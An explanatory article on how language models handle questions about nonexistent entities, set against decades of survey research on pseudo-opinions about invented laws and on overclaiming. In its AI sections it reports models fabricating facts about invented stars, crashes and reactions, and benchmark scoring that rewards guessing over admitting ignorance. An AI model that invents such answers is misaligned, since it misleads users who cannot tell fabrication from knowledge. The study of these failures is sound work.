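# Abstention and fabricated opinions when language models are asked about things that do not exist

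## What is being asked when the thing does not exist

People sometimes answer questions about things that do not exist, and so do language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Survey researchers have studied this in people since the 1940s by including a *fictitious issue*, a question about a law, policy or thing they invented, in a questionnaire. A substantive answer is a *pseudo-opinion*, because the respondent cannot know anything about the subject. Researchers test language models similarly by asking about a *nonexistent entity*, meaning a person, place, product, law or concept that someone made up for the test. Some models decline to answer, while others supply a name, a date or a description.

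Around 1980 the political scientist George Bishop asked people whether they favoured repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975. No such act existed, but a third gave a firm opinion, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a news item from the University of Cincinnati. Language models can also answer questions about things that do not exist. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made up a star, Bolo-03459, for a test set called SyntHal. When asked which constellation the star belongs to, one model answered "Scorpius", although the researchers were looking for a refusal.

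Both questions assume that their subject exists, and both are easy to answer in the right form without knowing anything. They differ in whether an answer can be marked false. "Repeal it" cannot be, because Bishop asked for an attitude, but answering "Scorpius" to the star question makes a false factual claim about where to find a star that does not exist.

### Four situations that look alike

A user who reads "I don't know" cannot tell which of four situations applies, and each calls for a different reply. The thing may not exist. It may exist without the model having learned of it, or it may have appeared after the model's training data ended. Or the thing may be real and familiar, but the question about it may have no single right answer.

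Nonexistence is hard to establish because nobody can check everything. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 invented terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They counted an item as nonexistent if the exact phrase never appeared, under four patterns of capital letters, in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. This is a good test, but it doesn't prove nonexistence. When they rechecked a subset, a web search flagged 4.6% of the items as existing, and 6.9% had close variants in use. Their findings held up without those items. Lu and colleagues compared their own invented subjects with Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata and found no match for 2,995 of 3,000 prompts. They describe the names as likely gaps in a model's knowledge, which is the most anyone can claim without the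 full training data.

An *unknown entity* is anything a model has no usable information about, whether or not it exists. A real village festival that one local newspaper mentioned once can be as unknown to a model as an invented festival, and there is some evidence that models treat the two alike. Jung and Gonen measured how often models declined questions about invented concepts, rare real ones (15 or fewer appearances in the document collection) and common real ones (500 or more). Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, the rate for invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with the rate for rare ones and at only 0.31 with the rate for common ones. If a model cannot distinguish obscure things from imaginary ones, it can honestly say "I have no information about that festival", but it would be overclaiming to say "there is no such festival".

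Models can also be ignorant to different degrees, though their refusals read the same. Lu and colleagues point out that a model that declines a question about a real subject may not know the subject at all, or may know it but never have seen the particular fact in its training data. The fact may even have been in that data without the model learning it.

Training data stop at a *knowledge cutoff*, so a model cannot distinguish a product launched the following month from an invented one. More often, the cutoff makes an answer out of date. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares a made-up answer with an outdated one. In the first, a model describes Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, as known for its unusual collections. In the second, a model whose data end in September 2023 names the Tokyo games as the latest Summer Olympics, although Paris has since hosted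 them. The paper counts only the first as a *hallucination*, the usual word for content a model makes up, because the second is consistent with the model's training data. This distinction is sensible for someone trying to repair the model, but the user gets a wrong answer in both cases.

Other questions have a real, perhaps well-documented subject but no single right answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, separates "subjective" questions, which depend on a person's viewpoint, from questions with no agreed answer. Another category covers questions that rest on a false premise, and the question about the invented star belongs there.

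The question "Should the Public Affairs Act be repealed?" is hard to place in this scheme because it asks for an opinion about an invented act. A model that replied "opinions on the Public Affairs Act differ" would seem properly cautious, but it would fail to correct the false premise and leave the user believing that the act exists.

### What a reply can make up

A reply can fabricate the subject's existence, a fact about it, or an attitude towards it. The answer "Scorpius" invents a fact about the star and implies that the star exists. A reply can also imply existence without inventing a fact. If a user asks when an invented society began and the model replies that no founding date is on record, the model has declined to invent a date but has still treated the society as real. Jung and Gonen found enough of these replies to give them their own category, but they count that category as declining,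 so their headline error rate leaves it out. The resulting undercount is probably modest, since these replies made up a larger share of the refusals about common real concepts than of the refusals about invented ones.

Models also sometimes reject a nonexistent thing and then make up something related. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that rejected the invented thing and found false or invented claims in 11. When they asked about a made-up "Delta Air train crash", one model from the French company Mistral replied that this was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving an airport shuttle train in Los Angeles, with an exact date.

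A person can fabricate an attitude even towards something real. Survey researchers call an answer to an opinion question a *nonattitude* when the respondent has no stable view on the subject. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, traces concern about such answers to voting studies of the 1950s, which found an electorate far removed from the rational citizens of democratic theory. A pseudo-opinion goes further because its subject does not exist, so the respondent could not have had a view on it.

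With a model, it is less clear whose attitude is in question. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025) argue that a model should not answer requests for its personal opinions, because such requests treat it as a person. But a model can also invent other people's attitudes. *PhantomFill* (2026) tests this by showing a model a social media post with no visible replies and asking how readers reacted. A made-up reaction is a false factual claim, whether or not the model can hold opinions of its own.

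### How a model produces a reply

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Other software picks one of those tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. After the question about Bolo-03459, the probabilities might be, to use made-up numbers, 30% for "Scorpius", 20% for "Orion", 15% for "I" as the opening of "I don't know", and small amounts for thousands of other tokens. If the software always picks the most likely token, the user gets "Scorpius" every time. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, about one reply in seven will begin as a refusal.

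So the same model can decline a question and answer it a minute later. Declining is one of the possible continuations, and a model has no separate mechanism for it unless training has built something that works like one. The 30% is the chance that the word "Scorpius" comes next, not the model's estimate of the chance that the star lies there. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* makes the same point to working scientists, that a model predicts plausible continuations and does not look up verified facts.

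Training sets the probabilities, usually in stages. *Pretraining* adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text, and the result is a *base model*. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues the process on example prompts paired with responses to imitate, some of which may be "I don't know". *Preference tuning* shifts the model towards responses that judges rated better than the alternatives, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement learning*, more generally, lets the model make attempts, scores them and makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Developers now often base the score on something a computer can check, such as the answer to a maths problem.

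Every one of these stages can move probability between "Scorpius" and "I don't know" without teaching the model anything about stars.

### Declining, and being right about how sure to be

*Abstention* means declining to give the requested answer, but researchers define its scope differently. Kirichenko and colleagues include replies that express uncertainty, add caveats or answer only part of the question. Wen and colleagues also treat abstention as a spectrum that includes partial abstention ("I can't say, but I suppose it might be..."), but they exclude replies that ignore or reframe the question. Anyone comparing abstention rates from two studies needs to know which replies the researchers counted in each.

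Two error rates matter, and lowering one tends to raise the other. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of questions about nonexistent entities that a model answers as if the entity were real. Jung and Gonen call their version the hallucination rate. *Over-refusal* is declining a question the model could have answered correctly. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) measure both in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* using matched pairs of questions, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*.

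On 100 such pairs, a model that declines 90 of the invented questions and 30 of the real ones has a false acceptance rate of 10% and declines 30% of the real questions. A model that declines everything has a false acceptance rate of 0% but is useless. In practice, the models that did best on Jung and Gonen's invented concepts, including Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to decline more often on common real ones.

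The 30% in that example is an upper limit on over-refusal, because the model may never have learned about some of those 30 novels, and it was right to decline those. A test measures over-refusal more accurately if its real items are so familiar that the model almost certainly has the answer, so *Pride and Prejudice* is a good choice.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence in each answer. If 70 are right, it is calibrated at that level, and if only 50 are, it is overconfident. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* illustrates this with weather forecasts, where it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain.

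However, calibration is measured over a batch of answers, so it can hide errors about things that do not exist. Suppose 20 of those 100 questions are about invented stars, so every constellation the model names for them is wrong. If the model gets 70 of the other 80 right, its overall accuracy is still exactly 70%, and it counts as calibrated even though it gives 70% confidence to claims about stars that do not exist.

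### Detection or training

A model may decline to answer because something inside it marks the name as unfamiliar and that signal produces the refusal. Alternatively, the refusal may depend on how people trained the model and asked the question. In that case, a model whose training rewarded caution will decline much more often than one whose training rewarded answers, whatever either has stored about the subject.

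Some findings support the second account. In *PhantomFill*, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could answer in ordinary prose, it declined in 98% of trials to describe the reaction to the post without replies. When it was given a form with a required field for the readers' sentiment, it invented a reaction in all 40 trials, though it had no more evidence than before. Training can also encourage models to make up answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, find that most popular benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits ignorance.

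A model might still detect that something is missing and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports roughly this pattern in models trained to reason at length, which carry internal information about whether a problem is solvable yet often fail to decline the unsolvable ones. An observer might also wrongly attribute a refusal to detection. Itai and colleagues isolated a pattern of internal activity tied to declining questions about invented things, and others tied to declining ambiguous questions and harmful requests. Strengthening or weakening one of these patterns in a small model also changed how often it declined the other kinds of question. If refusals with such different causes share internal mechanisms, a refusal alone is weak evidence that the model detected anything about the name.

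Matched pairs of real and invented titles help here. A model that declines questions about *Starlight Reverie* and *Pride and Prejudice* equally often is just cautious. If it declines only those about the invented novel, it is responding to something about the title, though Jung and Gonen's correlation suggests this may be rarity rather than nonexistence itself.

It is also unclear why two-thirds of Bishop's respondents gave no firm opinion on the act. Some may have searched their memories and found nothing, while others may say "don't know" readily. An interviewer can ask them why but has only their answer to go on. Researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times, compare copies from before and after a stage of training, and alter its internal activity to see whether it still declines to answer.

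## How many people give opinions on invented laws and issues

The share of people who give an opinion on a law that does not exist depends heavily on how the question is worded. In American surveys around 1980, about a third did so when the question offered only "for" and "against", and about a tenth when it also offered "no opinion". The most famous figure, 70%, is more than thirty years older, and nobody has been able to check it.

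### The Metallic Metals Act

In March 1947 the magazine *Tide* published "How Do You Stand on Sin?", an article by Sam Gill, the marketing research director of Sherman & Marquette. Gill had asked people which of four statements came closest to their opinion of the Metallic Metals Act, a law he had made up. They could call it a good move for the United States, a good thing that should be left to the individual states, all right for foreign countries but not needed at home, or of no value at all. According to Gill, 70% had an opinion. He also asked whether people favoured incest, a word most of them did not know, and a third said yes.

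All four statements about the Metallic Metals Act treat it as real, and none lets people say they have never heard of it. Gizmodo's *The Metallic Metals Act Shows People Always Bluffed About Politics* calls "of no value at all" the correct answer and says that only about 4% of those with an opinion chose it. But someone who picks that statement is judging the act just as much as someone who supports it. More than half preferred to leave the matter to the states.

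The survey methodologist Stanley Payne retold Gill's result in *Public Opinion Quarterly* at the start of the 1950s, in an article on meaningless questions, and asked for more research into this kind of error. Most pollsters thought such questions were ridiculous and bad for the profession's reputation, so little research followed for almost thirty years. The story spread anyway, and the number changed. In one retelling, 60% had an opinion and most of those were in favour. The majority in favour is easy to explain, because two of Gill's four statements call the act good, and the one about the states was the most popular. The 60% may come from confusing the share who had an opinion with the share who chose the statement about the states, but this is a guess.

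The 70% figure can't be assessed from Gill's own account because, as Gizmodo points out, Gill never said how many people took part, how they came to be in the survey or how hard the interviewers pressed them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, survey researchers at the University of Michigan, looked for documentation around 1980, found none and concluded that the study was an anecdote. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) reports their conclusion that the figure was apocryphal. *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2023) still lists it alongside the results of properly documented surveys.

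Although the story is called apocryphal, Gill may well have asked the question and got roughly those answers. Some later surveys with no "don't know" option have produced rates as high. But without a sample size or a method, we can't use the 70% to estimate how many people give opinions on invented laws.

An academic study from the year before had a similar result. Eugene Hartley asked college students how close they felt to people of various nationalities, three of which he had invented, and most of the students did not question the invented ones. This is a little less surprising than Gill's result, because a made-up nationality looks real in a long list of real ones, and a student who feels distant from all foreigners can answer without recognising the name. Schuman and Presser later found that pseudo-opinions were a real source of error, but less common than either early study suggested.

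### A third without a filter, a tenth with one

Two teams working independently published the first well-documented results in 1980. Bishop and colleagues, in Cincinnati, asked about an invented Public Affairs Act. Schuman and Presser, in Michigan, asked about a Monetary Control Act and an Agricultural Trade Act, which were real bills but so obscure that hardly anyone could have heard of them. Schuman and Presser (1984) archived more than 200 of their question-wording experiments, from 34 surveys, in *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980*. Most of the surveys drew random samples of adults in households across the 48 contiguous states.

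Both teams split their respondents at random. One half were asked only whether they were for or against. The other half got a *don't-know filter*, wording that explicitly offers "no opinion" or first asks whether the person has an opinion. Tom Smith's *Educated Don't Knows* gives an example of the explicit offer, in which the interviewer asked whether people favoured or opposed the Agricultural Trade Act, then added "or do you not have an opinion on that issue?"

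Without a filter, about a third of respondents in each study took a side. With one, the share dropped to around a tenth, and *Other problems with polls* puts it at up to 10% for the Public Affairs Act. Adding the few words of the filter therefore removed roughly two-thirds of the pseudo-opinions. It is harder to explain why the remaining tenth of respondents gave an opinion when they could easily have declined.

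The two designs measure slightly different things. A few respondents may have read about a real bill and formed a genuine opinion, whereas the researcher knows that nobody has read about an invented one, which is why Sturgis and Smith prefer invented bills. The two kinds are easily confused, and Andersen and colleagues describe the Agricultural Trade Act, a real bill, as fictitious. The difference seems to have mattered little in practice. If many of the Michigan respondents had known about the real bills, they should have given opinions at a clearly higher rate than the Cincinnati respondents, and they did not.

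In both studies, less educated people and black people were more likely to give pseudo-opinions, while men and younger people were more likely to do so only in some versions of the question. Bishop and colleagues speculated that black respondents may have been reluctant to admit ignorance to interviewers who seem to have been mostly white.

Less educated people answer questions about invented issues more often than better-educated people do, which reverses the usual pattern. On ordinary survey questions, Smith notes, people who did not finish high school typically fail to answer two to three times as often as people with a college education. The gap tends to widen as questions get harder, because better-educated people have more information to draw on. That advantage disappears when the issue is invented and nobody can have any information about it.

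A question about Portugal fell between these two cases. Schuman and Presser asked whether its new military government was trying to move towards democracy, a real issue but a remote one for most Americans. Less educated respondents were still more likely to give no opinion, by 16 percentage points without a filter and 14 with one. Smith considers that a small gap for such a difficult question.

Adding a filter to the questions about the three acts reduced the difference between education groups to less than two percentage points on each. Smith takes this as a reason to prefer the filtered form. On a question about something nobody can know, everyone should give no opinion and education should make no difference. The filter brings the results closer to both.

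### Three invented issues in one survey

One invented act is weak evidence for a general claim, because its name might sound important or familiar. In 1986 Bishop, Alfred Tuchfarber and Robert Oldendick published a larger experiment, "Opinions on Fictitious Issues", which used three invented issues and again gave only some respondents a filter. Around a third of those without the filter gave an opinion, as before.

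People who gave pseudo-opinions also tended to answer more of the other survey questions, so their answers partly reflect a general readiness to answer, not only a reaction to the name "Public Affairs Act". Education and race again predicted who answered, but only without the filter. None of the characteristics the researchers examined predicted a pseudo-opinion on any of the three issues when the filter was used.

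When only about a tenth of people answer, there are few pseudo-opinions to compare, so a modest difference between groups would be hard to detect. The experiment therefore does not establish that the groups differ only in how much pressure they feel to answer, although its subtitle, "The Pressure to Answer Survey Questions", suggests that explanation.

When a later survey by Bishop and colleagues asked about repealing an invented "1995 Social Security Reform Act", between 22% and 25% of respondents gave an opinion, according to Faunalytics' *The Illusion Of Public Opinion*, an article for animal advocates who commission polls. That is lower than a third, although nearly every American knows of Social Security.

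### Britain in 2006

Sturgis and Smith wanted to know whether people outside the United States would do the same, and what would happen with the kind of question pollsters normally ask. In August 2006 they added questions to a regular face-to-face survey in which the polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed ten people in each of 210 parliamentary constituencies. Half of the respondents heard that Parliament was considering a Monetary Control Bill, and the other half heard that it was considering an Agricultural Trade Bill. Neither bill existed in Britain, and the names came from Schuman and Presser.

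Respondents chose from a card with five options ranging from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with "neither support nor oppose" in the middle. The card had no "don't know" option. If someone said "don't know" or "I've never heard of it" unprompted, the interviewer wrote that down and did not press for an answer. Sturgis and Smith counted only support and opposition as pseudo-opinions. By that count, 15% of respondents gave a pseudo-opinion on the Monetary Control Bill and 11% gave one on the Agricultural Trade Bill.

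These rates are less than half the unfiltered American ones, but the British were not necessarily more honest. Between a fifth and a quarter of respondents chose the middle option, which the American questions did not have. Sturgis and Smith suspect that many of them used it to express uncertainty without admitting ignorance, so that it worked as a weak filter. If these respondents are included, between 31% and 40% chose an answer from the card, which is close to the American rate of a third. The headline rate therefore depends heavily on whether the middle option counts as an opinion. The two publics may still behave differently, since some people who chose the middle option might have said "don't know" if it had not been there.

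The British study measured more about its respondents than the American studies did, though it did not compare versions with and without a filter. Neither education nor age made a difference on either bill. People who scored higher on a three-question quiz about politics were less likely to give a pseudo-opinion, although the effect was statistically significant only for the Agricultural Trade Bill. The earlier researchers had in effect used education as a stand-in for political knowledge, so the two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to.

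Interest in politics had the opposite effect, and a stronger one. On the Agricultural Trade Bill, each step up the scale of self-reported interest raised the odds of a pseudo-opinion by about 150%, which would raise a 10% chance of answering to about 22%. The effect was larger when the interviewer asked about interest in politics first, perhaps because people who had just called themselves very interested felt they ought to have a view.

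A later study by Roosmarijn de Geus and Jane Green, reported in UnHerd (2021), asked people which British parties they had heard of and included invented parties among the real ones. It found that people who paid close attention to politics were not always accurate.

Other effects appeared for only one of the two bills. Self-confident people were more likely to give an opinion on the monetary control bill, while men and supporters of the two main parties were more likely to give one on the agricultural trade bill. Who answers therefore depends partly on what the invented bill seems to be about, and there may be no fixed type of person who gives pseudo-opinions.

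### How much the format matters

In August 2019, Andersen and colleagues surveyed 1,288 members of a German online panel, aged 18 to 69, without an interviewer. They asked whether respondents' opinion of each of 14 organisations was mostly positive or mostly negative. Eight were real, including Greenpeace and the United Nations, and the researchers had invented the other six. A random half of the respondents saw a "don't know" option. The rest could skip a question by clicking "continue", but nobody told them this.

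Without the option, 86% of respondents gave an opinion of an invented "Environmental Court" and 40% of an invented "Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation". With it, these shares fell to 63% and 7%, and the average across all six organisations fell from about 66% to about 30%.

The table sets these results beside the earlier ones.

| Study | Subject | What the question offered | Share giving an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
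| Gill, 1947 | Metallic Metals Act | Four statements about the act | 70%, undocumented |
| Bishop and colleagues, 1980 | Public Affairs Act | For or against | About a third |
| Bishop and colleagues, 1980 | Public Affairs Act | For, against or no opinion | Up to 10% |
| Schuman and Presser, 1980 | Two real but obscure bills | For or against | About a third |
| Schuman and Presser, 1980 | Two real but obscure bills | For, against or no opinion | About a tenth |
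| Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986 | Three invented issues | No filter | About a third |
| Sturgis and Smith | Two invented bills | Five-point scale with a middle option | 11% and 15% |
| Andersen and colleagues | Six invented organisations | Positive or negative | 40% to 86% |
| Andersen and colleagues | Six invented organisations | Positive, negative or don't know | 7% to 63% |

Only comparisons within a study isolate the effect of the format, because participants saw a version chosen at random. Comparisons between studies also reflect differences in country, decade, subject and how people took part. The German panel's very high rates, for example, might reflect the online format, the habits of people who fill in many surveys, or the greater ease of giving an opinion of an organisation than of a bill.

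The filter lowered the rate in every experiment that tested it, but by very different amounts. In Germany it removed more than four-fifths of the opinions on the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation, whose name gives no hint of what it does, but only about a quarter of those on the Environmental Court. More people gave an opinion on the court when "don't know" was on the screen than on the foundation when it wasn't. Any single figure for how many people give opinions on invented things therefore depends partly on the name the researcher chose.

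### Whether real laws produce the same effect

Filters have a similar-sized effect on questions about real issues. Offering an explicit "don't know" option typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 percentage points, according to Smith's *Nonattitudes*, which draws on Schuman and Presser's work. On the invented and obscure acts, the share giving an opinion fell from a third to a tenth, or about 23 points.

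In 1978 the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. The share answering "don't know" was 4.7% when the question did not mention that option and 22.4% when it did. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (1988) reports that offering a similar option in a question about how the courts treat criminals had an effect in 1974 and generally did so again in 1982.

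These numbers are harder to interpret for real issues. A filter that removes an opinion on the Public Affairs Act removes a mistake, but someone whose opinion on the courts is filtered out may have had no view or may have been torn between two. Smith warns that discarding everyone who chooses "no opinion" also skews the sample, because on hard but real questions it removes more of the less educated respondents. Pollsters seldom use filters, mainly because they dislike losing answers, but Sturgis and Smith argue that keeping those answers gains little if many of them are pseudo-opinions.

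People also give opinions on real issues without knowing basic facts about them. In *Nonattitudes*, Smith describes Farber's 1956 survey of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois. Depending on the issue, 14% to 47% of people who could not define a term in the question still gave an opinion, as did 62% to 83% of those who did not know a basic fact about the issue. In a Gallup poll, 96% of Americans had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, but a quarter did not know whether it was balanced and another 8% wrongly thought it was.

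These may be real opinions rather than pseudo-opinions. Someone can sensibly want a balanced budget without knowing the current deficit, and Smith notes that people did not always need the missing fact to form a view.

In *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions*, Best and McDermott studied public opinion on the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed in 2001 after the September 11 attacks and which widened the government's surveillance powers. The act was often in the news, but most of the public knew little about it. In several experiments, they varied the wording, content and answer options of questions about the act. Reported opinion varied greatly between versions, even when the questions were about substantially the same thing. Best and McDermott attribute this to uninformed people searching the question itself for clues.

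Best and McDermott present this as the first test of such effects on actual policy. Schuman and Presser also used real bills, but chose them for their obscurity, as substitutes for invented ones. The Patriot Act is a better test of whether the problem affects questions that pollsters actually ask, and apparently it does. But opinions on the Patriot Act can't show how many people had no view. Some came from people who knew the law and some from people who did not, and even an informed person may answer differently when a question mentions wiretaps than when it mentions terrorism. Every opinion on the invented Public Affairs Act is a pseudo-opinion, so counting them gives the rate directly.

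By the early 1990s, opinion researchers routinely added a false question to surveys as a rough measure of how readily respondents answered without knowing anything. The German results show how rough that measure can be. A pollster who asked the panel about the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation, and offered "don't know", would have put the rate of such answers at 7%, while one who asked about the Environmental Court would have put it at 63%.

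## Why people answer: guessing, inferred meaning and overclaiming

The German panel gave far more opinions on the Environmental Court than on the Herbert-Schmaar-Foundation, although neither existed. If people were guessing, the name should hardly matter. Yet guessing was the first influential explanation for unfounded opinions, and the evidence for it came from questions about real issues.

### Answers that change at random

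American election researchers interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960, repeating several policy questions. The political scientist Philip Converse found that the answers were very unstable. On a typical question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

Smith sets out why Converse, writing in 1964, thought people had not really changed their minds. The national totals hardly moved, so real changes in one direction would have had to cancel out those in the other almost exactly. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart. Random answering would produce this pattern, whereas gradual changes of mind would make the match worse over time.

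Converse proposed that some people had a fixed view on an issue and everyone else answered at random. Suppose that 30 people in 100 have a fixed view and 70 toss a coin at each interview. At the second interview, half of the 70 will repeat their answer by chance, so 65 people look consistent and 35 switch sides. The 35 who switched are all coin-tossers, so half of them should repeat their latest answer at the third interview. The 65 who looked consistent include the 30 with fixed views, so about 73% of the 65 should give the same answer again.

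Converse's data fitted this model almost perfectly on one question, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The data fitted less well on the other questions, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who really had changed their minds. On this reading, up to 80% of the public had no real position on some issues.

Several political scientists reanalysed the interviews and attributed the unstable answers to vague questions instead. Someone with a steady view on foreign aid can answer a vague question about it differently each time, which looks much like answering at random. Converse replied that the same team had written questions on other subjects that produced stable answers, and that candidates for Congress had answered similar policy questions coherently. Smith finds the comparison with candidates weak, because Converse had no repeated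 interviews with them and their questions were often worded differently.

Asking about an invented issue settles only part of this dispute, because people can hold a stable view of whatever the act's name suggests. Smith therefore expected answers about invented issues to be somewhat consistent over time, whereas random guessing would produce no consistency beyond chance.

### Saving effort

Someone who isn't guessing at random may still be making very little effort. In 1991, the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the idea of *satisficing*, or settling for a good-enough result, to surveys. To answer a question properly, a person has to understand it, search their memory, form a judgement and fit that judgement to one of the available answers. A satisficer hurries through all four steps, or skips the search or the judgement altogether.

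Andersen and colleagues point out that people may expect "I don't know" to bring follow-up questions. In that case, answering "favour" is quicker, even though "I don't know" might seem to take the least effort.

Satisficing predicts fast answers but not an even split between the two sides, because choosing at random is only one shortcut. Some people agree with any statement the interviewer offers, and others always pick the middle or one end of a scale.

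### Working out what the act must be

Schuman and Presser suggested that people make "an educated (though wrong) guess" about what an unfamiliar act does, and then give a sensible opinion on what they have imagined. Survey researchers call this the *imputed meaning* hypothesis. Smith applies it to the Monetary Control Act. A respondent who supports programmes to curb inflation takes the act to be one of them and therefore supports it. The reasoning is logical, but the act dealt with bank regulation.

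If this is how people answer, their opinions should follow from their general outlook, and names that contain clues should attract more opinions than names without them. Schuman and Presser found some evidence for this account. About two-thirds of those who took a side on the Agricultural Trade Act supported it, whereas random answers would have produced about half. In recordings of 35 respondents, most made remarks suggesting that they were trying to work out what the question meant. In Britain, Sturgis and Smith found that opinions on their invented bills correlated with confidence in the government.

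Andersen and colleagues are not convinced by any of this. They argue that a tendency to agree would also produce a two-thirds majority, and that people who trust the government might also be those who hurry through surveys. Someone who thinks aloud in front of an interviewer, they add, may only want to look conscientious.

Habits from ordinary conversation help explain why people would look for a meaning. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term *implicature* for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal words. *How We Do Things with Surveys*, which treats polls as a restricted kind of conversation, gives the example of respondents who are asked how happy they are and then how satisfied they are. They infer that the second question must mean something different, because otherwise the interviewer would have no reason to ask it.

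An interviewer who asks about the Agricultural Trade Act similarly implies that the act exists and that an ordinary person could have a view on it. Respondents expect researchers to ask only sensible questions, and they feel obliged to answer in return. This explains why people reply but does little to explain how they choose an answer. Someone who wants to cooperate could pick one at random, as could an uncooperative person who wants to finish the interview.

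### What response times show

Andersen and colleagues reasoned that answering at random takes less time than working out a meaning. They showed each organisation on a separate screen of an online questionnaire and recorded how long each person took to answer. They then checked whether people were more likely to give an opinion when they answered faster than was usual for them, and whether people who were generally faster gave more opinions.

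People were about one percentage point less likely to give a pseudo-opinion when they took a second longer to answer than their own average, and those who were on average a second slower than other people were three or four points less likely to give one.

The one-point effect is better evidence about how people arrive at an answer, because it compares people with themselves. But it is very small, and it was not statistically significant in most of the subgroups the researchers examined. The difference between fast and slow respondents is larger, but it may partly reflect what kind of person rushes through paid surveys, although the researchers adjusted for age, education, interest in politics and the number of surveys each person had recently completed.

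Slow respondents complicate the result further, because the published coefficients imply that the chance of giving an opinion began to rise again after roughly five or six seconds. Few people were that slow. The average answer took about three seconds, and nine in ten took less than 5.25. A small group may stop and work out a meaning. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2020), in *Using Fictitious Issues to Investigate Cognitive Processes in Surveys*, had presented the same data as evidence for both explanations, with some people answering quickly and others thinking first. In the 2023 article they put much more weight on satisficing, partly because deliberate answers were so rare.

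Speed is a doubtful way to separate the two explanations, however, because people can quickly see what an Environmental Court might be for. The direction of their answers is more revealing. When the screen offered no "don't know" option, 69% were positive about the Environmental Court and 17% were negative. For the German Nuclear Forum, 33% were positive and 33% were negative. A habit of clicking "positive" would have favoured both names about equally, and random answers would have split evenly on both, so at least some people were responding to the words. The even split on the Nuclear Forum could reflect either guessing or a public divided over nuclear power.

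Andersen and colleagues reach a similar compromise. They think people process the name only briefly and tend to give up when it contains no clues. This account keeps the imputed meaning hypothesis's idea that people infer meaning from the name, but drops the idea that they deliberate carefully. The evidence for the inference is indirect, since the researchers never asked anyone what they thought the organisations did.

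They also wanted to know whether people would give fewer pseudo-opinions if they understood that having no opinion was acceptable. They tested this only with the "don't know" button, without telling anyone in words that they could use it. The button sharply reduced pseudo-opinions. If it had worked mainly by giving hurried people an easy way out, it should have affected fast respondents most, but it had no detectable effect on the link between speed and answering.

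All of this comes from a paid online panel. People may feel more pressure to seem informed, and may think harder about what to say, when an interviewer is in the room.

### Real items mixed with foils

Someone who gives an opinion on an invented act may be bad at telling real things from invented ones, or may be quick to claim knowledge of anything. A single question cannot show which. The *overclaiming technique* separates the two by mixing real items with *foils*, which are invented items meant to catch false claims of familiarity.

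Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, gave 137 students a list of 150 items, including historical names, scientific terms, books and consumer products. Thirty of the items were invented foils. The students rated their familiarity with each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). They claimed at least some familiarity (any rating above 0) with 44% of the real items and 25% of the foils.

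The researchers scored the answers with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists first used to study perception, such as how well people hear faint tones. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the idea. Each item feels familiar to some degree. Real items feel more familiar than foils on average, but the two overlap, because a foil may resemble something real and a person may not recognize a real name. A person claims to know an item when the feeling of familiarity is stronger than a personal cut-off, called the *criterion*.

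Two formulas separate the ability from the cut-off:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real items that a person claims to know, and F is the share of foils that they claim to know. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.20) is about −0.84.

The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average familiarity of real items and that of foils. A person with a d′ of zero cannot tell the two apart. The measure c is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point, where a person favours neither "yes" nor "no". A person with a negative c readily claims to know things, while a person with a positive c is cautious.

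Suppose two people fill in a questionnaire with 120 real items and 30 foils. Person A claims 96 real items and 6 foils, so H is 0.80 and F is 0.20. Then d′ is about 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and c is 0. Person B claims 114 real items and 15 foils, so H is 0.95 and F is 0.50. Since z(0.95) is about 1.64 and z(0.50) is 0, d′ is about 1.64 and c is about −0.82.

| | Real items claimed (H) | Foils claimed (F) | H − F | d′ | c |
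|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Person B | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.64 | −0.82 |

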